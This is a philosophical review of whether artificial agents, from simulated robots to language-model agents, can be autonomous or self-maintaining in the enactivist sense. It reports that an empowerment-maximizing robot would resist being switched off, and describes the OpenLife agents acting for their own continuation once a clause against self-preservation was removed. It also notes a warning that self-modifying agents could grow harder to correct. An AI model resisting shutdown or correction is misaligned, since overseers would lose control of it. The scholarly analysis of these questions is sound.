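### Does a simulation maintain anything?

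The habits and the glider exist only in computer programs. The philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and one could say that a simulated metabolism digests nothing. Froese and Ziemke were cautious, noting that enactivists disagree.

Functionalists reply that whether a simulation has the property it simulates depends on the property. A simulated storm isn't wet because wetness requires water, but a program that simulates an accountant's sums produces real sums. If autonomy consists in how processes depend on one another, then a program whose states depend on one another in the right way could really be autonomous. The glider is a good case for this view because it is itself a pattern of states, so there is no material glider for the program to leave out.

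The robot's lack of a body is also a fairly minor problem. An engineer could install the habit-based controller in a physical machine with wheels and light sensors. The machine's movements, and the record they reinforced, would then be real.

The controller would still depend on a computer, and this objection is harder to dismiss. In a cell, metabolism replaces parts that break down. In the robot, electronic memory preserves the weight of each node whether or not the robot revisits the state, and the weight falls only because the program subtracts from it. If someone pauses the program, the weights stop falling. Similarly, a copy of a glider saved before its destruction can later carry on from the same point. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their model contains no thermodynamics, and they call habits dissipative only in the sense that changes in the model are irreversible.

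A functionalist can answer that laboratories keep bacteria frozen for years and then revive them. Surviving this pause doesn't show that food is unimportant to active bacteria. An animal's habits also depend on neurons that the habits do not make.

The comparison with bacteria shows that a system can pause and restart and still maintain itself. But a thawed bacterium goes back to rebuilding its own parts, while a restarted program goes back to relying on hardware that it does nothing to preserve. The glider and the robot's habits therefore maintain themselves as patterns without maintaining the hardware they depend on. The intermediate position can count this as a form of self-maintenance, but Nave's criterion rules it out because it requires a system's activity to sustain the structures that channel it. An animal's habits don't settle this disagreement, because they depend on a living body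 that does maintain itself. Barandiaran and Moreno included such a body in their definition of cognition.

### Goals from keeping options open

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a general quantity that would give an artificial agent goals without anyone specifying a task. Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it will sense next.

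Let A be the agent's action and S' its next sensor reading. In a given state, empowerment is

E = max [H(S') − H(S'|A)],

where H is uncertainty in bits and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The expression in brackets is the information that the action provides about the next reading. Empowerment is high if the agent has many actions with different, noticeable results.

Suppose a robot can sense its position on a tiled floor and can move one tile north, south, east or west. In the middle of the floor, the four moves lead to four different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and both leave the robot where it is. That leaves three possible readings, so its empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If walls surround the robot, every move leads to the same reading and its empowerment is 0.

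Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is intrinsic, because it depends only on how an agent's actions affect its own sensors. It applies to any body and requires no outside reward. It is also sensitive to threats that a more specific measure would miss. A robot that has been switched off can still have a full battery, but it has no empowerment. A robot that acted to keep its empowerment above zero would therefore resist being switched off. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximized empowerment survived even when energy was scarce.

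Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the limit of an agent's viability because, they argue, an agent with no influence on its world can't recover without help. Someone who faints is a counterexample. For a minute or so they can't do anything that affects what they perceive, but their body usually revives them without help. A living body does much of its self-maintenance without using the loop between senses and actions.

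Guckelsberger and Salge also conclude that agents driven by empowerment are autopoietic, because an agent that maintains its empowerment also maintains its ability to keep doing so. This conclusion is too strong, because such an agent may protect its sensors and motors without producing them. They also admit that they assume a boundary between agent and world without showing that the agent maintains it.

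An enactivist can also object, as Froese and Ziemke did to the robot with a "thirst" input, that installing a quantity in a machine doesn't make the machine care about it. Empowerment is less arbitrary than a reward for staying on one half of a table, but a robot whose empowerment falls loses nothing of its own unless something else is at stake. Guckelsberger and Salge largely accept this. They say that maximizing empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and that it makes features of the world genuinely relevant only to an agent whose existence is already precarious. Maximizing empowerment would then be a way to protect what the agent has to lose, which something like metabolism or a network of habits would still have to supply.

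### Goals as expectations

Active inference, which applies the free energy principle to perception and action, turns goals into expectations. The agent has a statistical model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. It also has a current belief about those states, written q(s). Its variational free energy is

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log₂ p(o).

The first term measures how far the current belief is from the one the model implies given the observation, and is 0 if the two are the same. The second term, called surprise, is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. An agent can reduce the first term by changing its belief, and can reduce future surprise by acting so that its observations match what it expects.

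For example, suppose a simulated animal expects to be in the shade 80% of the time and in the sun 20% of the time. In its model, its skin feels warm with probability 0.9 in the sun and 0.1 in the shade. Its skin now feels warm. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise is −log₂ 0.26, or about 1.94 bits. If the animal still believes there is an 80% chance that it is in the shade, the first term adds another 0.74 bits, for a total of 2.69 after rounding. Revising its belief to a 69% chance of sun removes the first term. To reduce the surprise, it has to move. If it walks into the shade and its skin feels cool, which has a probability of 0.74, the surprise is only about 0.43 bits.

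To plan, the agent compares possible courses of action by the free energy it expects from each. Its behavior looks purposeful without a separate reward, since "wanting" to be in the shade is the same as expecting to be there. This is somewhat plausible for an organism. An animal that survives must usually be in states compatible with survival, so we can describe its body as expecting them.

In the example, however, the preference for shade comes entirely from the 80% figure, which a programmer chose. If the programmer had written 20%, the same equations would have made the animal seek the sun. This is again Froese and Ziemke's objection to imposed values. Minimizing free energy explains how an agent can pursue its expectations but not why those expectations are its own.

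In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer raise a more general objection. The free energy principle separates an agent from its surroundings by a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside statistically independent. They argue that this differs from a boundary that a system produces through its own operation. The principle also assumes that the system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of each of its possible states stays constant. But living things can change what they need to survive. Caterpillars eat leaves, for example, but many become butterflies that can live only on liquids.

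An artificial agent could learn its expectations instead of receiving them from a programmer, and revise them as its body or surroundings changed. But learning alone would not make those expectations good for the agent. After long enough in the sun, the simulated animal might come to expect warm skin and stay where it was, even if the heat was damaging it. We could count this as a mistake by the animal's own standard only if we could show that its activity sustains something the heat threatens.

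## Are language models and AI agents closed or self-maintaining?

Language models learn their expectations from data, and many now work as agents that choose actions for hours with little supervision. As with simulated animals, learning alone does not give them norms of their own. It also matters whether their activity sustains anything, which depends partly on the loops they contain.

### Loops in a language model

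Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain how language models work by using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Like most later models, it is a transformer, a type of network that generates text as follows:

1. The program splits the text so far into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers.
2. The lists go through 96 blocks of calculation in a fixed order. Each block relates the tokens to one another and transforms the result.
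3. The last block's output yields a probability for each of 50,257 possible tokens, and the program picks one partly by chance.
4. The program adds that token to the text and starts again, until the model produces a stop signal or the text reaches its maximum length.

The first three steps make up one forward pass, which contains no loop. Adding the token to the text creates the loop. Barandiaran and Almendros call this feedback "externalized", because the model has no memory between passes and only the text carries over. (Programs usually store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.) The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout.

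An agent has a wider loop than a language model alone, because software around the model lets it search the web, run code and keep notes, and returns the results as text. If the agent edits a program and a test then fails, the model's next input includes the error message.

A slower loop can run through training. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, describes an agent whose outputs become data that reshape its foundations. It calls this "autopoietic closure" and warns that such an agent could become more self-consistent and harder to correct. The term is loose by Maturana and Varela's standard, since retraining changes the weights but doesn't make the chips. Still, this loop has something in common with the brain, where activity gradually changes the connections that channel it.

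A single forward pass is not a candidate for operational closure because it runs in one direction. The loop that feeds each generated token back into the model meets the bare definition while a reply lasts, but so does a program that keeps adding one to a number. An agent's loop is the best candidate because it adds a circuit through the agent's surroundings, and Varela found such a circuit in the nervous system too.

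It is less clear what would be closed. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say whether the system is the text, the transformer or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They do not ask which of these is operationally closed, so any answer is an inference from Varela's definition. The weights are a poor choice because nothing happens in them until someone runs the model, and one set of weights can serve thousands of unrelated conversations.

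A running conversation fits the definition better, because each token depends on earlier ones and affects later ones. But a chatbot stops after each reply, so the loop normally includes the user. An agent with tools and memory can continue without a user, and its notes connect one session to the next. It therefore seems the most plausible closed unit, although its boundary is vague. If a company replaced the underlying model but kept the notes, it would be hard to say whether it was still the same agent.

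### Why enactivists deny that these systems are autonomous

Barandiaran and Almendros (2025) judge language models by the same three conditions for agency that Tomczyk used. They do not require metabolism, because they think a network of habits can also generate norms.

A language model is not an individual in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense, because it does not produce or sustain itself. People build and maintain it, and its replies do not change its weights. Its norms come from a loss function, a formula for measuring error that its developers chose, and not from anything it needs to keep going. Barandiaran and Almendros think a model is partly the source of its own activity, because the text it produces changes what it does next, but it still needs a prompt to start. They compare the model to a library that talks, and conclude that its output has the structure of purposeful writing because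 people wrote the training texts for purposes.

The point about individuality applies most strongly to the weights. An agent that rewrites its own notes is affected by its own actions, though it still relies on others for its upkeep. Some of the evidence about norms is also out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can find their mistakes when asked but never notice them otherwise. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, now often correct a step without being asked. So a model can apply a standard as it works, but the standard may still come from its training.

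In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behavior from whether its standards of success come from the system itself. A reinforcement learner does well on the first test because it judges whole courses of action, including their delayed effects. It fails the second because a programmer defines the reward. Rafiee and Sutton think language models fail both, because they imitate human text and depend on outside signals for evaluation.

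That seems too harsh on the first question. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Such a model does some of the evaluating, although people wrote the principles. Rafiee and Sutton's verdict on autonomy still holds because it also rests on where the standards come from. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest it could involve battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence.

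Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving agents internal variables, such as energy and temperature, with a preferred range for each. The agent's reward could then be

r = r_task − λc,

where r_task is the reward for the task, c is the cost of leaving the preferred ranges and λ is the weight of that cost. Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a job but overheats, at a cost of 4. If λ is 2, the total is 2 and the job is worth doing. If λ is 3, the total is −2 and the agent would do better to stop. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage, but in the example a large enough reward would do exactly that. How much the agent's condition counts depends on a number that the programmer chose.

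*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) applies the theory of participatory sense-making to conversations between people and language models. In this theory, people make meaning together when their interaction begins to sustain itself and influences everyone in it. This requires at least two autonomous participants. Cuffari and colleagues accept the earlier verdict that language models are not autonomous, so talking with one does not count as participatory sense-making. A model adapts to the user, but it has no standards of its own to defend. A friend who keeps hearing about the same problem may get tired or worried, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely.

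They call the result "susceptive sense-making", in which the person takes up the model's words and does all the work of giving them meaning. They hypothesize that this makes conversation more laborious, and cite chat logs in which users tried to stop ChatGPT from answering before they had finished explaining a request. Much of this evidence comes from early versions of ChatGPT. Developers could also train a chatbot to become impatient, so a lack of friction can't rule out autonomy. The paper relies on Barandiaran and Almendros for its conclusion, so it adds no independent support. But it extends the organism reading to conversation by locating the meaning in the living participant.

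### Closure as a circle of efficient causes

Rubin and colleagues make a more general case, based on a definition of organizational closure as a circle of efficient causes. In Aristotle's terms, the wood is the material cause of a table and the carpenter is its efficient cause. In a cell, an enzyme is an efficient cause of the molecules it helps to make. A closed system produces its own efficient causes. A car factory isn't closed in this sense, because it doesn't make the robots that build its cars.

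The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen developed this idea from 1958 onward as a way to stop a regress. If a catalyst makes a product, something must make the catalyst, and something else must make that. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives Rosen's solution in a form that Matteo Mossio and colleagues used:

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f).

Here f is the metabolism, which turns raw material A into product B. The repair process Φ makes f from B, and β makes Φ from f. Rosen ends the regress by letting B act as β, so that everything except the raw material is made inside the system. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) objects that this step doesn't follow from the rest of the model, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things.

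Rubin and colleagues argue that no algorithm fully captures such a circle. They begin with David Hilbert's attempt in the 1920s to reduce mathematics to rules for manipulating symbols. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it. Church and Turing then defined algorithms as rule-governed procedures for manipulating symbols. Rubin and colleagues conclude that symbol manipulation cannot capture all of meaning or eliminate self-reference. They think algorithms also fail to fully capture the physical self-reference of an organism that produces the conditions of its own existence. They acknowledge that this step from logic to biology is not a deduction.

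They also use "non-computable" in an unusual sense. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of life, and deny only that an algorithm can fully describe how a system produces its own conditions. They attribute stronger claims mainly to Rosen, that no algorithm can generate an organism's behavior and that no finite set of axioms can capture it. They say Maturana, Varela and later enactivists mostly make a weaker claim, that computation does not explain life and mind.

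Rubin and colleagues defend Rosen against one counterargument. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues solved the equations in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions, including themselves, as inputs. Rubin and colleagues reply that this solution relies on a notion of computability that includes calculations that never end. If every computation must end, they say, someone would have to check that all the loops close in finite time. This leads to the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

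This reply doesn't work against the equations as written. The halting problem rules out a general method for all programs, but one can still show that a particular program stops. The equations even have a solution that takes only a few steps to check. Let B be a rule that turns any item x into the function "always return x", and let f be the function that always returns B. Then:

1. f(A) = B, whatever A is.
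2. B also plays the part of β, so Φ = B(f), the function that always returns f.
3. Φ(B) = f, because Φ returns f whatever it receives.

These functions are nothing like a cell, but they show that an algorithm can handle this kind of circularity. Rubin and colleagues also say the equations misrepresent Rosen's original model, which may be a better defense. They call their conclusions on this question provisional.

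Their main biological example is also doubtful. They say that enzymes cannot fold their active sites outside a cell's organization, and that the cell cannot maintain that organization without folded enzymes. But around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease and found that it could refold and work again in a test tube.

Rubin and colleagues grant that current AI systems have features that partly resemble closure. Models adjust to what they read in a conversation, agents act and observe the results, and stored memories affect later behavior. But these feedback loops carry only information and changes of state. They do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible, because people supply the objectives, training, chips and electricity. Rubin and colleagues therefore call these features "engineered approximations of closure".

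This accurately describes current systems, and it would hold even if closure were fully computable. It is also consistent with Nave's requirement that a system's activity sustain its structure.

### Could a machine be closed anyway?

Even if no algorithm fully describes closure, a machine might still have it, because a machine is a physical object and its program describes only part of what it does. A laptop warms the desk it sits on whatever program it is running. A machine that built and repaired its own parts could be closed because of those physical processes, as a cell is. If no algorithm fully describes closure, that means only that running the right program would not be enough to produce it.

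*Integral Biomathics* reports Rosen's conclusion that living systems cannot be realized in computational universes, but it also quotes his remark that inanimate systems can show any property an organism has. It recommends further work on the conditions for building artificial organisms in physical space. Rubin and colleagues also consider artificial cells and chemical networks possible routes to a minimal form of autonomy, so they do not object to artificial systems as such.

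*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes a stricter view, following Rosen's student Aloisius Louie in treating closure as all-or-nothing. It concludes that adding mechanical components never produces closure because the transition is discontinuous. But adding a part can cause a discontinuous change, as when fitting a clasp allows an open necklace to close. To exclude machines, one would have to show that no possible part could produce closure. The all-or-nothing view still counts against describing today's agents as partly closed.

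### Agents that have to pay for themselves

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to build language-model agents that act for their own continuation. One of the researchers was Takashi Ikegami, who had earlier helped build the simulated cell that moves toward its food. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. The system worked as follows:

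1. A timer woke the agent, and the software loaded text files describing who the agent was and how it should act.
2. The language model chose what to do, such as writing an essay, posting online or messaging another agent.
3. Background programs recorded the results in a network of linked statements, and the agent revised its own files for later sessions.
4. Each call to the model used up part of a budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

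At first the agents mostly replied to messages. The researchers then changed the instructions, removing a clause that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation and describing them as artificial life. Soon after, from late April, the agents started many more activities themselves. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effects of the new instructions.

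The text each agent wrote on its own also became more distinctive between early April and mid-May. Some agents ran on different language models, which could explain a constant difference but not so easily a growing one. Their accumulated memories may have contributed, although the researchers were also changing the software. The agents remained hard to tell apart when they talked to one another.

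The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself. From May 9 the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's income, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. It was the first money any of the agents had earned without an assigned task. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and could stop any agent. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. They report that models which solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them persist.

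The agents came closer to adaptivity than to self-maintenance. They saved, waited or changed strategy under pressure from their budgets, somewhat as a bacterium changes direction when its energy reserve falls. But the researchers decided that an empty budget counted as death. The weights and saved files would remain, so a new payment could presumably restart the agent.

One could reply that the budget is less arbitrary than a strip of tape across a robot's table, because computing costs money and the agent stops if nobody pays. If the agent earned that money itself, its activity would help supply something that the activity needs. Someone who accepts self-sustaining habits as a form of self-maintenance could accept this too. The agent would still fail Nave's criterion, because people would make and repair the hardware it paid to use.

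### Measuring mutual influence

Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, looks for autonomy in statistics. The data cover 11,042 project-months from 50 open-source software projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. These are communities of programmers and their code, so the study does not test AI agents. Gosme compares the developers' activity with how well the code's structure lasts, using the measure

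Γ = (share of changed files that survive) × (share of their original lines that remain).

If 90% of the files survive and 90% of their original lines remain, Γ is 0.81, about the average for mature projects.

Gosme then tests for Granger causality, which exists when the past of one series improves predictions of a second series beyond what the second's own past provides. A coupling ratio of 1 means that structure and activity predict each other equally well. Early in a project, activity predicts structure better than the reverse, and Gosme gives the ratio as 0.65 in one place and 0.71 in another. In mature projects the ratio is 0.94. The result depends on where Gosme ends the early phase. It held at three of the five dividing points tried and weakened or reversed at the other two.

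Gosme considers symmetry necessary but not sufficient for closure, because one series can predict another without producing it. An outside cause, such as a software release schedule, could also affect both series.

Even the claim that symmetry is necessary is doubtful. A system that maintained its structure perfectly would keep it constant, and a constant cannot help predict anything. The measure therefore detects coupling rather than closure. In an agent like sami, it might show that memory files and behavior influence each other, but that could be true whether the agent earned its budget or was given it.
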